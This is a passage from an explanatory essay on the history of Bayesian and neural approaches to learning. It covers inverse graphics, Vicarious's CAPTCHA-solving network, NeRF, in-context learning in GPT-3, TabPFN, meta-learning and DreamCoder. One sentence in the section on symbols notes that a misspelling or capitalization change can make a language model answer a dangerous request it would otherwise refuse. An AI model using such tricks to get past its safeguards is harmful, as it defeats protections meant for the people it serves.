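The pose result was the most striking, but the test favoured Picture. Kulkarni and colleagues wrote that they chose the photographs to highlight the "distinctive value" of a graphics model. Most of the difficulty came from sitting people with hidden limbs, which the parts model handled poorly. Picture did better because its prior let knees bend only in natural ways. Even so, Picture often put the arms in the wrong place, and its contour detector needed uncluttered backgrounds.

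The baseline was also weak by 2015. A year earlier, Alexander Toshev and Christian Szegedy at Google had trained a deep network to output joint positions directly, with leading results on several standard tests. The parts model's one advantage over Picture was speed, so Kulkarni and colleagues ran it on 500,000 rendered bodies to learn proposals for their own system.

The object program makes lathe-like shapes, such as vases, by sweeping a cross-section along an axis. Picture came closer than SIRFS to reference models that experts had built by hand. But Kulkarni and colleagues conceded that SIRFS solves a harder problem, since it also recovers lighting and surface colours and assumes much less about shape.

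The three programs didn't fulfil Kulkarni's hope of leaving everything but the model to general-purpose inference, because each had its own inference settings. The face program changed hundreds of numbers together, the body program mostly changed one at a time, and the object program changed them in groups. Picture could in principle try every method on every problem, but the researchers had chosen which methods to use for each program.

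### Reading distorted letters

Amortized inference with a neural network can skip the search. *Using Synthetic Data to Train Neural Networks is Model-Based Reasoning* (2017) describes a test of this on CAPTCHAs, the distorted words that websites use to keep out bots. Networks trained on computer-generated CAPTCHAs were fast and accurate but brittle because, in Bayesian terms, they had learned to invert the wrong generative model. Making the generator more realistic helped.

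The San Francisco start-up Vicarious tackled the same puzzles with much more built-in structure. Its recursive cortical network, published in *Science* in 2017, is a generative model of outlines and surfaces. It was also one of the better performers on Omniglot.

*A detailed theory of thalamic and cortical microcircuits for predictive visual inference* (George, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2025) explains the structure with a square, which has four corners, each made of four short line segments. Every part can shift or change shape slightly. If the parts moved independently, the outline of a letter A would soon break apart, so connections between neighbouring parts keep it continuous. A separate layer fills in the surfaces and assumes that their appearance changes smoothly except at outlines.

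This separation lets the model recognise a familiar shape with an unfamiliar surface. In *From CAPTCHA to Commonsense* (2020), George, Lázaro-Gredilla and Guntupalli compared this ability to the way people recognise a chair made of ice the first time they see one. They also suggested people find QR codes hard to remember because the codes lack the smooth outlines of natural objects. A convolutional network can learn QR codes, or even patterns of noise, so it may lack this human bias.

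To interpret an image, the network has to choose between different sets of features that could explain the same dark pixels. Suppose that feature a darkens pixels 1 and 2, feature c darkens pixels 2 and 3, and feature b darkens all three. Each feature is present one time in ten. If all three pixels are dark, either b alone or a and c together could explain them. The prior probability of b alone is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081, compared with 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009 for a and c without b, so b alone is nine times as probable. Once b accounts for the dark pixels, they provide little evidence for a or c.

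The recursive cortical network makes such comparisons by passing messages up and down between its layers. It might read a shape as "m" on the first pass upwards, then change it to "un" on later passes because that fits better with the letters on either side. This procedure is not guaranteed to find the right answer in a network with loops, but it worked well enough on CAPTCHAs.

According to *This Machine Kills CAPTCHAs*, a news article from October 2017, the network learned to read Google's reCAPTCHAs from five undistorted examples of each character. Vicarious' *Common Sense, Cortex, and CAPTCHA* (2017) reports that it solved 66.6% of reCAPTCHAs, 64.4% of BotDetect's puzzles, 57.4% of Yahoo's and 57.1% of PayPal's. A CAPTCHA is usually considered broken if a program can solve it 1% of the time. People solve 87.4% of reCAPTCHAs, Inside Science reported. A program has to get the whole string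 right, so for a string of eight characters, 66.6% would mean about 95% accuracy on each character.

A conventional neural network scored higher on reCAPTCHA, at 89.9%, but it needed 2.3 million training images. Its accuracy also dropped severely when the letters were slightly further apart, while Vicarious's model stayed robust. When Vicarious tuned its model to a single style, it reached up to 90%. These results were evidence that built-in structure can replace a huge amount of data. As with BPL, though, the images were of written characters, whose outlines carry nearly all the information.

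### What became of Vicarious

Vicarious had first announced its CAPTCHA results in 2013. In a statement the company published at the time, co-founder Dileep George said its long-term strategy for human-level AI "starts with building a brain-like vision system". By 2017 he was more modest, and told Live Science that the work was "definitely a small step".

In their 2020 paper, George and colleagues argued that a unified vision model, which recognises objects, separates them from the background and fills in hidden parts, might at first perform worse than models built for one task. In the longer term, they thought unified models were "likely to win out due to their data efficiency and strong generalization".

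Vicarious moved into renting out industrial robots. According to The American Bazaar, it had raised about $250 million by the time Intrinsic, Alphabet's robotics-software company, bought it in April 2022. Intrinsic took on the chief executive, Scott Phoenix, and most of the business, while George and a smaller team went to DeepMind.

There, George and several co-authors turned the recursive cortical network from a piece of engineering into a theory of the brain. In a 2025 paper, they assigned its computations to particular layers of the visual cortex and used them to explain illusions in which people see edges that aren't there.

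On February 25, 2026, Google announced that it was absorbing Intrinsic, as SiliconANGLE reported. The same day, McCaleb (2026) announced in *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort* that George had left DeepMind to lead AI research at Astera, which has committed over $1 billion to the work over the coming decade. McCaleb wrote that current systems still need massive datasets for tasks that people learn from a handful of examples, which is very similar to what Lake and colleagues argued ten years earlier.

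### Networks that skip the search

Most vision researchers instead trained networks to turn a photograph into a label, a set of joint positions or a map of distances in a single pass. In 2014, the year of Toshev and Szegedy's pose network, David Eigen and colleagues at New York University trained a network to estimate the distance to every point in a photograph. People could mark the joints in training photographs and depth sensors could measure the distances, so nobody had to write a program describing how bodies or rooms look.

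Graphics programs remained useful as a source of training data. In 2024, Lihe Yang and colleagues built Depth Anything V2, which estimates distances from a single photograph. They trained a large network entirely on rendered scenes, for which a computer can calculate exact distances, then used that network's estimates on about 62 million real photographs to train smaller networks. Picture had also learned its proposals from rendered scenes, but unlike Depth Anything V2, it then checked its answer against the photograph.

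Generative models also took on tasks that had once needed specialised systems. In 2025 Thaddäus Wiedemer and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that the video model Veo 3 could outline objects, detect edges and solve simple visual puzzles when they described the task in words, although nobody had trained it specifically to do so. The 2020 forecast was therefore right that unified models would become very successful, but these were neural networks trained on enormous amounts of data rather than data-efficient models with built-in outlines and surfaces.

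### The return of the rendering loop

In 2020 Ben Mildenhall and colleagues brought back the full cycle of guessing, rendering and comparing with neural radiance fields, or NeRF. A NeRF is a small neural network that stores one scene. Given a point in space and a viewing direction, it outputs a colour c and a density σ, which measures how strongly the point blocks light. To calculate a pixel, the renderer follows a ray from the camera through the scene and adds up the colours along it:

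C = Σᵢ Tᵢ (1 − exp(−σᵢδᵢ)) cᵢ, with Tᵢ = exp(−Σⱼ₍ⱼ<ᵢ₎ σⱼδⱼ)

Here δ is the distance between neighbouring points on the ray, and Tᵢ is the share of light that gets past everything in front of point i. A dense wall therefore hides whatever is behind it. Every step in the formula is smooth, so gradient descent can adjust the network until its images match the photographs.

NeRF minimises the squared difference between rendered and real pixels. With fixed noise, this is equivalent to maximising the bell-curve likelihood that Picture uses to compare pixels. But NeRF has no prior over faces, bodies or mugs, and it returns one scene instead of a range of possible ones. It makes up for the missing prior with more data. The original version typically needed dozens of photographs from known positions and a day or more of training for each scene.

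In 2023 Bernhard Kerbl and colleagues replaced the network with a large collection of coloured, partly transparent blobs. This method, Gaussian splatting, can render new views in real time. It describes the scene explicitly, as Picture did, but does not mark which blobs belong to a chair.

These methods draw more on differentiable rendering, which calculates how an image changes with each part of the scene, than on probabilistic programming. Picture supported gradients for a restricted class of programs, but Kulkarni and colleagues credited the idea to earlier work on renderers. The 2021 review *Understanding in Artificial Intelligence* also describes Picture as building on a differentiable renderer, and lists later inverse-graphics systems that used neural networks to produce symbolic scene descriptions.

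By 2025, networks could do much of the reconstruction without the loop. Picture had received an honourable mention for best paper at the field's main conference, according to the MIT-based research centre that supported it (CBMM, 2015). Ten years later, VGGT, by Jianyuan Wang and colleagues at Oxford and Meta, won the best paper award at the same conference. VGGT takes anything from one photograph to hundreds and estimates camera positions, distances and three-dimensional points within seconds. It is a fairly standard transformer, the type of network used in language models, with little built-in geometry.

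Wang and colleagues still got more accurate camera positions when they added a traditional optimization step, which projects the estimated points back into the photographs and adjusts the estimates until they line up. Checking a guess against the image therefore remains useful, at least for final adjustments.

Meta's SAM 3D, released in November 2025, recovers a whole object from one photograph, the task closest to that of Picture's object program. It works on many kinds of everyday objects, even when they are partly hidden, and in its developers' tests people preferred its reconstructions to those of other recent methods by at least five to one. Meta trained it on synthetic scenes and on real photographs for which people had picked the best of several candidate shapes. In effect, the network learned from these examples a prior over objects that no one could have written as a short program.

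A few groups still write scenes as programs. *3DP3* (2021) applies probabilistic programming to three-dimensional scenes, and *From Word Models to World Models* (2023) combines probabilistic programming with language. In the 2023 paper, a sentence such as "there's at least two green cans" becomes a condition on a program that generates tabletop scenes. The graphics engine Blender can then draw scenes that satisfy the condition, and the program can estimate how many green mugs there are. Such a program tracks each object separately, which makes counting easy, but someone first has to specify what kinds of object might be on the table.

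### "Nearly all tasks in computer vision"

In 2015, the Princeton computer scientist Jianxiong Xiao attributed a bigger aim to Picture than the paper had. Kulkarni and colleagues had written of "a broad class of generative scene perception problems". Picture came nowhere near achieving the aim Xiao described. Neural networks became the leading systems for recognition, pose and depth, and a single network can now handle many tasks, as Picture's general-purpose inference was supposed to do.

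Xiao was closer to right when he called Picture the "beginning of modern revisit for inverse-graphics reasoning". Rendering a guess and correcting it did become a standard way to reconstruct a scene from many photographs, although gradient descent replaced random sampling and most of the people who made it work came from outside probabilistic programming. He also thought Picture addressed one of the field's most basic questions, how best to represent a scene, which is still open. Coloured blobs are enough to show a kitchen from a new angle, but a robot picking up a mug also needs a representation that separates the mug from the table.

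## How pretrained neural networks came to learn from few examples

In 2016 Lake and colleagues criticized neural networks for needing far more examples than people do, and for needing retraining whenever the task changed. The philosopher Peter Carruthers had gone further in 2002, writing that there were "principled reasons" to think such networks could not explain one-shot learning (quoted in Rothschild's *The New Associationism*, 2026). But in 2020 a network that OpenAI had trained to predict text learned new tasks from a few examples without retraining.

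### GPT-3

Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI described this network, GPT-3, in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). GPT-3 was a transformer, a type of network in which each position in a text can draw information from any earlier position. It had 175 billion weights, and OpenAI trained it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), using about 300 billion tokens of text.

Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on each task by putting solved examples in its input, usually between 10 and 100, followed by an unsolved one, and letting it continue the text. Its weights did not change. This ability to pick up a task from examples in the input is called in-context learning.

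| Task | No examples | One example | Many examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | 76.9% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Adding three-digit numbers | 34.2% | 65.5% | 80.4% |
| Adding five-digit numbers | 0.7% | 3.5% | 9.3% |
| Removing stray characters from a word | 8.3% | 45.4% | 67.2% |
| Reversing the letters of a word | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Trivia questions | 64.3% | 68.0% | 71.2% |

The examples made little difference to the trivia scores, probably because GPT-3 had either learned the fact in pretraining or hadn't. The task of removing stray characters from a word is better evidence of learning, because few web pages contain anything like "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n" for "succession". But GPT-3 couldn't reverse a word however many examples it had, and when judging whether a word meant the same thing in two sentences, it was right 49.4% of the time, no better than guessing.

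Lake and colleagues warned in 2016 that nobody could pre-train a personal assistant on every concept it might encounter. GPT-3's performance suggested that such exhaustive training was unnecessary. Given a definition of the invented word "farduddle" (to jump up and down really fast), the model wrote a sensible sentence about an excited little sister doing farduddles.

### Why training on many tasks leads to Bayesian predictions

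A short mathematical argument explains how training a network only to predict can produce a network that learns. Suppose the training data come from many tasks. A generator repeatedly picks a task h with probability P(h) and uses it to produce some examples D and then one more outcome y. The network receives D and assigns each possible outcome a probability q(y|D). Its log loss is −log q(y|D) for the outcome that occurs, so the loss is large when the network assigned that outcome a low probability.

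Now take all the cases in which the network sees the same examples D. Different tasks could have produced them, so the next outcome varies. It occurs with probability

P(y|D) = Σₕ P(y|h) P(h|D)

This is the Bayesian posterior prediction. Each task makes its own forecast, and the forecasts count in proportion to how probable each task is, given the examples. The network's average loss is

Σ_D P(D) Σ_y P(y|D) [−log q(y|D)]

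Adding and subtracting log P(y|D) inside the brackets splits this into two parts:

Σ_D P(D) Σ_y P(y|D) [−log P(y|D)] + Σ_D P(D) Σ_y P(y|D) log [P(y|D) / q(y|D)]

The network can't change the first part, which is the unpredictability that remains even for an ideal learner. The second part is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far q is from P. It is never negative and is zero only when q equals P for every D that can occur. Lowering the loss therefore pushes the network towards the posterior prediction. Samuel Müller and colleagues proved this for their "prior-data fitted networks" in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (2021).

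A network can be trained to predict flips of many coins, each with a probability p of landing heads drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Three flips all come up heads with probability ∫p³dp = 1/4, and four flips with probability ∫p⁴dp = 1/5. So out of 1,000 coins, about 250 start with three heads, and about 200 of those land heads again. The best output after three heads is therefore 200/250, or 4/5. On those 250 coins, a network that outputs 4/5 has an average loss of 0.50, compared with 0.69 for one that outputs 1/2 and 0.93 for one that outputs 0.99, which is badly wrong about the 50 coins that land tails.

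Bayes' rule gives the same answer. The prior is flat and the likelihood of three heads is p³, so the posterior density is 4p³, and the average of p under it is ∫p × 4p³dp = 4/5. But nobody has to build Bayes' rule or a list of possible biases into the network. Gradient descent moves the network's prediction toward 4/5 because the loss is lowest there.

The network's prior is the mix of tasks it trains on. If 99 training coins in 100 are fair and the other has two heads, the best estimate of the probability of heads after three heads in a row is only 0.54. If there are two training coins, which land heads 20% and 60% of the time, it is 0.59, even if the coin being tossed has two heads. Daniel Wurgaft, Noah Goodman and colleagues studied this in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025). Depending on how varied the training tasks were and how long training lasted, their transformers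 behaved either like a Bayesian who had memorized the training tasks or like one whose prior covered the whole family of tasks. Goodman had led the work on the probabilistic programming languages Church, WebPPL and Pyro.

Training a network this way is a form of amortized inference, so it avoids the slow search that had held back probabilistic programming. The training requires only samples from the program, whereas MCMC requires a formula for the posterior, at least up to a constant factor.

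However, this result describes the best possible network, and a real one may be too small or stop training too soon to match it. The result also applies only to data that can occur in training. If every training sequence has 20 flips, the loss doesn't determine what the network does at flip 50. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025), small transformers trained on sequences of 20 steps matched the exact Bayesian uncertainty almost perfectly at that length, but their error grew steadily on sequences of 30 and 50.

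Within its training range, a network can match a structured model very closely. In *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026) trained a transformer on 100,000 practice games sampled from Tenenbaum's Bayesian model of the number game. On 51 new sets of numbers, the transformer's predictions had a correlation of 0.997 with the Bayesian model's.

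### Do language models follow Bayes' rule?

The internet is not a collection of coins, and nobody knows what mix of tasks it contains. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, argued that a similar process is nevertheless at work. A document tends to stick to one topic and format, so a model that predicts text well must infer what kind of document it is reading. Suppose the input is "France: Paris. Japan: Tokyo." This could be a list of capitals or of largest cities. Adding "Australia: Canberra" rules out largest cities, and after "Brazil:" the model should expect Brasília rather than São Paulo. Xie and colleagues treat the shared property as a hidden concept, and the prediction is

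P(output | prompt) = Σ P(output | concept, prompt) P(concept | prompt)

with the sum running over concepts. They tested the idea on a small artificial dataset, in which hidden Markov models generated the documents. Both transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network, learned in context from it. Some quirks of real language models also appeared. The order of the examples mattered, and in some cases no examples worked better than a few. Larger models did better in context even when they were no better at predicting the training text, which the simple derivation above doesn't explain.

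The evidence that fit this account least well came from Sewon Min and colleagues, who replaced the correct labels in prompts with random ones (*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, 2022). Accuracy barely fell across 12 models, including GPT-3, though a model that inferred a rule from the labels should have done much worse. A defender of the Bayesian account can answer that the models were recognising a familiar task. A few film reviews followed by "positive" or "negative" are enough to identify the task, even when the labels are assigned at random. This answer is reasonable, but it means that some of the apparent learning was closer to retrieving a task the models already knew.

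Fabian Falck, Ziyu Wang and Chris Holmes raised a more technical objection in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024). When the order of the data carries no information, as with coin flips, a Bayesian's predictions must satisfy certain consistency conditions. For example, a Bayesian who has seen three heads might give heads a probability of 4/5 on the next flip. This rises to 5/6 if that flip is heads and falls to 2/3 if it is tails, but the average of the two, weighted by how likely each outcome is, must still be 4/5. Falck, Wang and Holmes found that several large language models violated these conditions.

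Another proposed mechanism is gradient-based learning. *The Bayesian Reflex* (2026) cites theoretical work showing that a transformer can do this with the examples in its input, in a single pass and without changing its weights. This need not conflict with the Bayesian account, because it concerns how the network computes its answer. On simple problems such as fitting a straight line, gradient descent and Bayesian inference can give nearly the same predictions.

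Bayesian inference therefore describes small networks trained on a known mix of tasks very well, but it describes large language models less closely. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends this account to models of practical size, but it is hard to test there because nobody can write down the prior that a model learns from the internet.

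### TabPFN

The idea has had its clearest practical success with tables, where deep learning had long done worse than methods based on decision trees. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) presents TabPFN, a transformer trained entirely on artificial tables.

To make a table, a program draws a random graph of causes and effects. It feeds random noise in at the top of the graph, and each link transforms the values passing through it, for instance with a small neural network or a decision tree. Some points in the graph become the columns of the table and one becomes the target. The program then hides some of the target values, and the transformer learns to fill them in. Hollmann and colleagues trained TabPFN on about 100 million of these tables, which took two weeks on eight graphics cards. A user can then give TabPFN a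 whole real table, say of patients and diagnoses, and get predictions in one pass, with a probability for each possible answer.

On 29 classification datasets, TabPFN scored 0.939 on average with default settings, and CatBoost, the strongest of the older methods, scored 0.752. Tuning raised the scores to 0.952 and 0.822. In 2.8 seconds, TabPFN also beat a combination of the best older methods that had been tuned for four hours. These scores exaggerate the gap because they set the worst method to 0 and the best to 1 on each dataset, however close together they were. The datasets had at most 10,000 rows and 500 columns, but 76% of the datasets on the benchmarking site OpenML have fewer than 10,000 rows. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* suggests that TabPFN's advantage may not hold everywhere.

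For small tables, TabPFN comes closer than any probabilistic programming language to what DARPA wanted from PPAML. The user doesn't need to choose an inference method or even write a model. The program that generates the training tables still contains a structured Bayesian model, but only TabPFN's developers have to understand it.

### Learning to combine words

Critics had also said that neural networks could not combine familiar parts in new ways. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that anyone who understands "dogs chase cats" also understands "cats chase dogs". Systems that work by rules and symbols have this property automatically. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that neural networks lack it and so cannot be good models of the mind.

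*Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023) tested people and a network on the same invented language. In one version, "dax" means a red circle, "wif" a green one and "lug" a blue one. "Fep" repeats the previous word's colour three times, "blicket" puts one colour between two copies of another, and "kiki" swaps what comes before it with what comes after. So "wif blicket dax" means green, red, green, and "wif blicket dax kiki lug" means blue, green, red, green. The 25 participants saw 14 examples, then interpreted 10 new instructions and got 80.7% right.

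The network was a standard transformer with only 1.4 million weights. Lake and Baroni trained it on 100,000 small tasks, each with its own randomly generated grammar, so it could do well only by working out the meanings from the examples given. On the test, it had to learn a new grammar with its weights frozen. It got 82.4% right when it sampled its answers. When it always gave its most probable answer, the best of ten training runs got everything right.

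The network also made human-like mistakes, such as translating every word into exactly one circle, though this is less impressive because Lake and Baroni had put such mistakes into the training data at about the rate people make them. The 2026 study by Lake, Jagadish and Jiang is more convincing. They trained a larger network on error-free tasks and then on the answers of 166 people to other sets of rules. It learned the human biases from those answers and predicted the original participants' answers slightly better than the 2023 network had.

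An ordinarily trained transformer got 99.27% of the answers wrong on a standard benchmark in which a network sees one example of "jump" and then has to follow instructions such as "jump around right twice and walk thrice". With Lake and Baroni's method, the same kind of transformer got 0.22% wrong. But the method failed every time on the benchmarks' longer sequences and new sentence structures. Lake and Baroni concluded that it works when a new task resembles the practice tasks. They built no rules into the network, but they wrote the program that generated the grammars, so someone still had to know what kind of structure the network should learn.

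### Can a network inherit a prior?

In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2025), McCoy and Griffiths tried to transfer a Bayesian prior directly into a neural network. They started from a Bayesian model by Yuan Yang and Steven Piantadosi that learns artificial languages, such as the set AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on, often from ten examples or fewer. The model prefers languages with short descriptions. McCoy and Griffiths sampled 25,000 languages from a similar prior and used MAML, a meta-learning method, to search for starting weights that would help an LSTM learn new languages.

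On 56 test languages, the prepared network needed about as many examples as the Bayesian model, whereas an identical network with random starting weights needed about ten times as many. The prepared network took at most five minutes per language, while the Bayesian model took between a minute and seven days.

Unlike the Bayesian model, the network could also learn from 8.6 million words of English that parents had spoken to their children. Preparation hardly mattered with that much text. According to the 2023 preprint by McCoy and Griffiths, the prepared network's perplexity, roughly the number of words it was choosing between, was 19.67, compared with 19.75 for the ordinary one. Preparation helped more when data were scarce. It lowered the perplexity of a small network trained on a thirty-second of the text from 57.4 to 51.2. The prepared networks were usually also better at nested phrases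 such as "the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen", which makes sense because repetition was one of the building blocks of the artificial languages.

It is doubtful that the network inherited the prior. In *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025) found that networks prepared on languages chosen for their complexity learned new languages as well as networks prepared on languages chosen for their simplicity. Preparing a network on one language could help as much as preparing it on 5,000, provided that the language required something useful, such as counting. The benefit disappeared in a type of network that can't count properly. They concluded that the preparation gives a network useful mechanisms, such as counters, rather than a preference for simple languages.

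Tarshish and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"*, found that the network's success also depended on stopping training early. McCoy and Griffiths had trained it on each new language for only 6 to 15 passes through the examples. With more passes, it began to memorize them and got worse on new strings. McCoy and Griffiths had also counted only the 25 most frequent strings when scoring it. In a language where some number of As must come before the same number of Bs, a network trained on 1,000 strings, with at most 16 As, was right up to 38 As and wrong after that. With 100,000 training strings, it was right up to 45. The Bayesian model had found the rule, so it was right for any number.

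These criticisms are strong, and the derivation helps explain them. It applies to a network whose weights stay frozen while it takes in the examples, but the McCoy and Griffiths network keeps changing its weights by ordinary gradient descent, and nothing in that second stage makes it keep following the prior. Still, going from 16 As to 38 is much more than memorization, and needing a tenth as many examples is useful whatever the explanation.

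### "Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?"

In 2025 Thomas Griffiths, who had defended structured Bayesian models in the 2010 debate, and Brenden Lake, who had built one such model, BPL, changed their position on what the evidence shows. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, written with Thomas McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Taylor Webb, they argued that neural networks had undermined the old argument for symbols in the mind.

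Griffiths and colleagues reject the claim that only symbolic systems can combine ideas, produce endless new sentences and learn from few examples. That claim supported an old argument that the mind must work with symbols, since people do all three. Language models can write a Shakespearean poem that proves there are infinitely many primes, a combination unlikely to be in their training data. About 67% of the sentences generated by GPT-2, an early language model, had a grammatical structure that no training sentence shared. Meta-learning and in-context learning had also shown that networks can learn from few examples.

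Griffiths and colleagues still see a role for symbols. They borrow a distinction from the vision scientist David Marr, who compared explaining the mind to explaining how birds fly. Aerodynamics explains why wings work, and feathers and muscles explain how a particular bird flies. Similarly, a grammar or a Bayesian model may describe the problem a mind has to solve and what a good solution looks like, while something more like a neural network solves it. The networks in their examples had all trained on the products of symbolic systems, such as language, computer code and mathematics, and Griffiths and colleagues think this training was critical.

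The number game gives this view some support. After Lake, Jagadish and Jiang trained their transformer to copy the Bayesian model, they trained it further on people's answers. Its correlation with new human judgements was then 0.81, compared with 0.66 for the Bayesian model. Given the numbers 66 and 78, the Bayesian model favours multiples of 6, a pattern most people miss. The further training shifted the network towards "even numbers". But a network trained only on the human answers reached 0.54. The Bayesian model was a good starting point, and people depart from it in ways that are easier to learn from data than to write down. Lake, Jagadish and Jiang add that this is a method for building models and that children's minds need not develop in the same order.

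A defender of symbols could reply that networks succeed because they have learned to implement symbols themselves, a possibility Griffiths and colleagues leave open. Millière thinks this is too simple, because transformers acquire something like variables, which can hold different values, but in a "fuzzy" form in which the variable and its value are never completely separate.

The other replies concern what networks still can't do. Griffiths and colleagues themselves list gaps in compositional behaviour. Image generators mix up which property belongs to which object, and a misspelling or a change in capitalization can lead a language model to answer a dangerous request it would otherwise refuse. In *Successive-cyclic movement in humans and neural language models*, three language models lacked people's sensitivity to the intermediate steps in the grammar of long questions. People have different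 gaps of their own, and got almost a fifth of Lake and Baroni's instructions wrong.

Ong and colleagues, who include Tenenbaum and Goodman, argued that meta-learning works only if the new task is similar enough to the training tasks. They also wrote that people build and revise whole theories of how the world works, and that probabilistic programs can represent this as a search for a better program. The failures on longer sequences in Lake and Baroni's experiment are good evidence for the first point. That point is a weaker objection to large language models, because few tasks are unlike everything in a training set that covers most of what people have written. Ong and colleagues called for combining the two approaches rather than treating them as rivals.

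### Trillions of words

The strongest objection is that large language models need far more data than people do. Griffiths and colleagues estimate that the models train on trillions of words, while a person needs about 10 million to 100 million to learn a language. Goodale and colleagues estimate that a model reads 100,000 to a million times as much language as a child hears. Even GPT-3, small by later standards, was trained on a few thousand times as much text as the higher estimate for a person.

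Networks now learn a new task from a few examples, but only after an enormous amount of training. People are also prepared, by evolution and by everything they see and touch, and some of a network's training may have to make up for its lack of that preparation. Comparing word counts alone therefore probably overstates the difference, but it is hard to believe that people's preparation accounts for all of a factor of 100,000.

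Models can learn some aspects of language from much less data than large models use. The BabyLM Challenge, which Alex Warstadt and colleagues first ran in 2023, limits entrants to training on 10 million or 100 million words. On the challenge's tests, many of which are about grammar, that year's best entries outscored models trained on trillions of words. Hosseini, Schrimpf and colleagues (2024) found in *Artificial Neural Network Language Models Predict Human Brain Responses to Language* that models could predict activity in the brain's language areas even when trained on a realistic amount of language for a child.

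No network trained only on a child's experience appears to have matched even GPT-3 at in-context learning, the ability to learn new tasks from the input. In 2025 Griffiths and colleagues wrote that networks trained on child-sized text, or on video from cameras worn by children, did not yet have strong symbolic abilities. In August 2026 Lake, Jagadish and Jiang still described giving a network some plausible innate structure and then training it on such video as future work.

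### Did deep learning stall?

The prediction that deep learning would stall without more built-in structure was wrong. In 2016, Lake and colleagues doubted that gradient descent in a fixed network could produce the ingredients of human-like learning, however much data it had. Transformers are fixed networks trained by gradient descent, and they can learn a new word, rule or task from a handful of examples. Rothschild wrote in June 2026 that opponents of neural networks "seemed to have backed the wrong horse", and noted that these networks also solve Mathematical Olympiad problems and write poetry.

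The transformer has more built-in structure than the networks of 2010. It can look up information elsewhere in its input, which Griffiths and colleagues compare to the way a computer addresses its memory, and this ability probably helps with in-context learning. But the design contains nothing about objects, causes, other minds or grammar, which is the kind of structure the critics had in mind.

The 2016 paper was right on a more basic point, that fast learning depends on already knowing a lot. It even allowed that networks might learn their structure from earlier tasks, which is roughly what happens in pretraining, but it wrongly doubted that enough data could supply that knowledge. Its doubts still stand on whether a network can learn as much as a child from as little data as a child gets.

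## Program induction after language models learned to write code

Language models learned to write computer programs because their training data contained a great deal of code. This mattered for program induction, which searches for a program that explains a set of examples, because the search had taken too long for all but very short programs.

### Why the search takes so long

Suppose a programming language offers 20 possible instructions at each step. There are 20⁵, or 3.2 million, programs with five steps, and a computer that checks a million programs per second can check them all in about three seconds. Checking every program with ten steps would take about four months, and checking every program with 15 steps would take about a million years.

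As with rejection sampling, faster hardware helps little, because a computer a thousand times faster can search through programs only about two steps longer in the same time.

Better guesses greatly shorten the search. Random guessing picks the right instruction one time in 20. A guide that picks it half the time would write a particular 15-step program about once in 33,000 (2¹⁵) attempts, which would take nine hours at one check per second. A guide that is right nine times out of ten needs about five attempts. Real searches are somewhat easier because several programs often do the same job, but the number of candidates still grows exponentially with program length.

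A Bayesian learner also has to choose between programs that fit the examples equally well. The usual prior gives a program of L bits a probability proportional to 2^−L, so the best program h for the data d is the one that minimises

L(h) − log₂ P(d|h)

The second term is the number of bits needed to describe whatever the program fails to predict. A program that lists the examples makes this term zero, but the program itself is long. In the number game, "powers of two" would therefore beat a long enough list.

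### Constraint solvers and DreamCoder

In 2015 Kevin Ellis, Armando Solar-Lezama and Joshua Tenenbaum tried to avoid checking programs one at a time. They treated the program as a set of unknowns and gave a constraint solver the conditions the program had to satisfy, such as reproducing the examples. If the solver can prove that no program with a certain first instruction produces the first example, it rules out all those programs at once. The system learned many visual concepts from a few images each, and some rules for English word endings.

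A solver normally returns one program, but a Bayesian wants a sample from the posterior. In 2016 the same three researchers got one by adding random conditions, such as requiring a random selection of the program's bits to contain an even number of ones. Each condition removes about half of the remaining programs, more or less at random, so those left at the end are close to a fair sample. To favour short programs, the researchers put more copies of them in the pool. They tested the method on 22 problems in text editing and simple programming. The method was elegant, but solvers slow down badly as programs get longer.

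DreamCoder, which Ellis, Tenenbaum and colleagues published in its final form in 2021, made the programs shorter instead. It starts with a few basic functions and a set of training tasks, and repeats three steps:

1. It searches for programs that solve the tasks, trying the ones its neural guide considers most probable first.
2. It looks for fragments that recur in the solutions and adds the most useful ones to its library as new functions. A fragment is worth adding if it shortens the solutions by more than it lengthens the library.
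3. It trains the guide on solved tasks and on "dreams", which are new tasks made by running random programs from the library.

If a 15-step program consists of the same five-step fragment used three times, adding that fragment to the library shortens the program to three steps. The library therefore makes the search shallower, and the guide reduces the number of branches worth trying.

Ellis and colleagues tested DreamCoder in eight areas, including list processing, drawing, building towers of blocks and physics. On 108 text-editing problems from a programming contest, it solved 3.7% within ten minutes before learning and 79.6% afterwards. It found 93% of 60 physical laws and formulas by starting with basic arithmetic and list operations, from which it first built vector operations that many of the laws and formulas share. It also rediscovered standard tools of functional programming from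 20 simple exercises, but this took about five days on 64 processors.

These are some of the best results program induction produced without language models. The library accumulated knowledge in a form that a person could read. But each area needed its own starting functions and training tasks, and nothing DreamCoder learned about text carried over to towers. It also needed a year of processor time for 20 exercises, which suggests that learning programming in general this way would have been hard.

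### Language models as the source of proposals

The language models that arrived at about the same time had already been trained on millions of programs. In July 2021 Mark Chen and colleagues at OpenAI described Codex, a GPT model with further training on public code. Given a description of a short Python function, Codex wrote a correct one 28.8% of the time. When it wrote 100 versions of each function, at least one was correct for 70.2% of the problems. With a model this accurate, even a crude search that generates many programs and runs each one is worthwhile, since a computer can run 100 short programs in moments.

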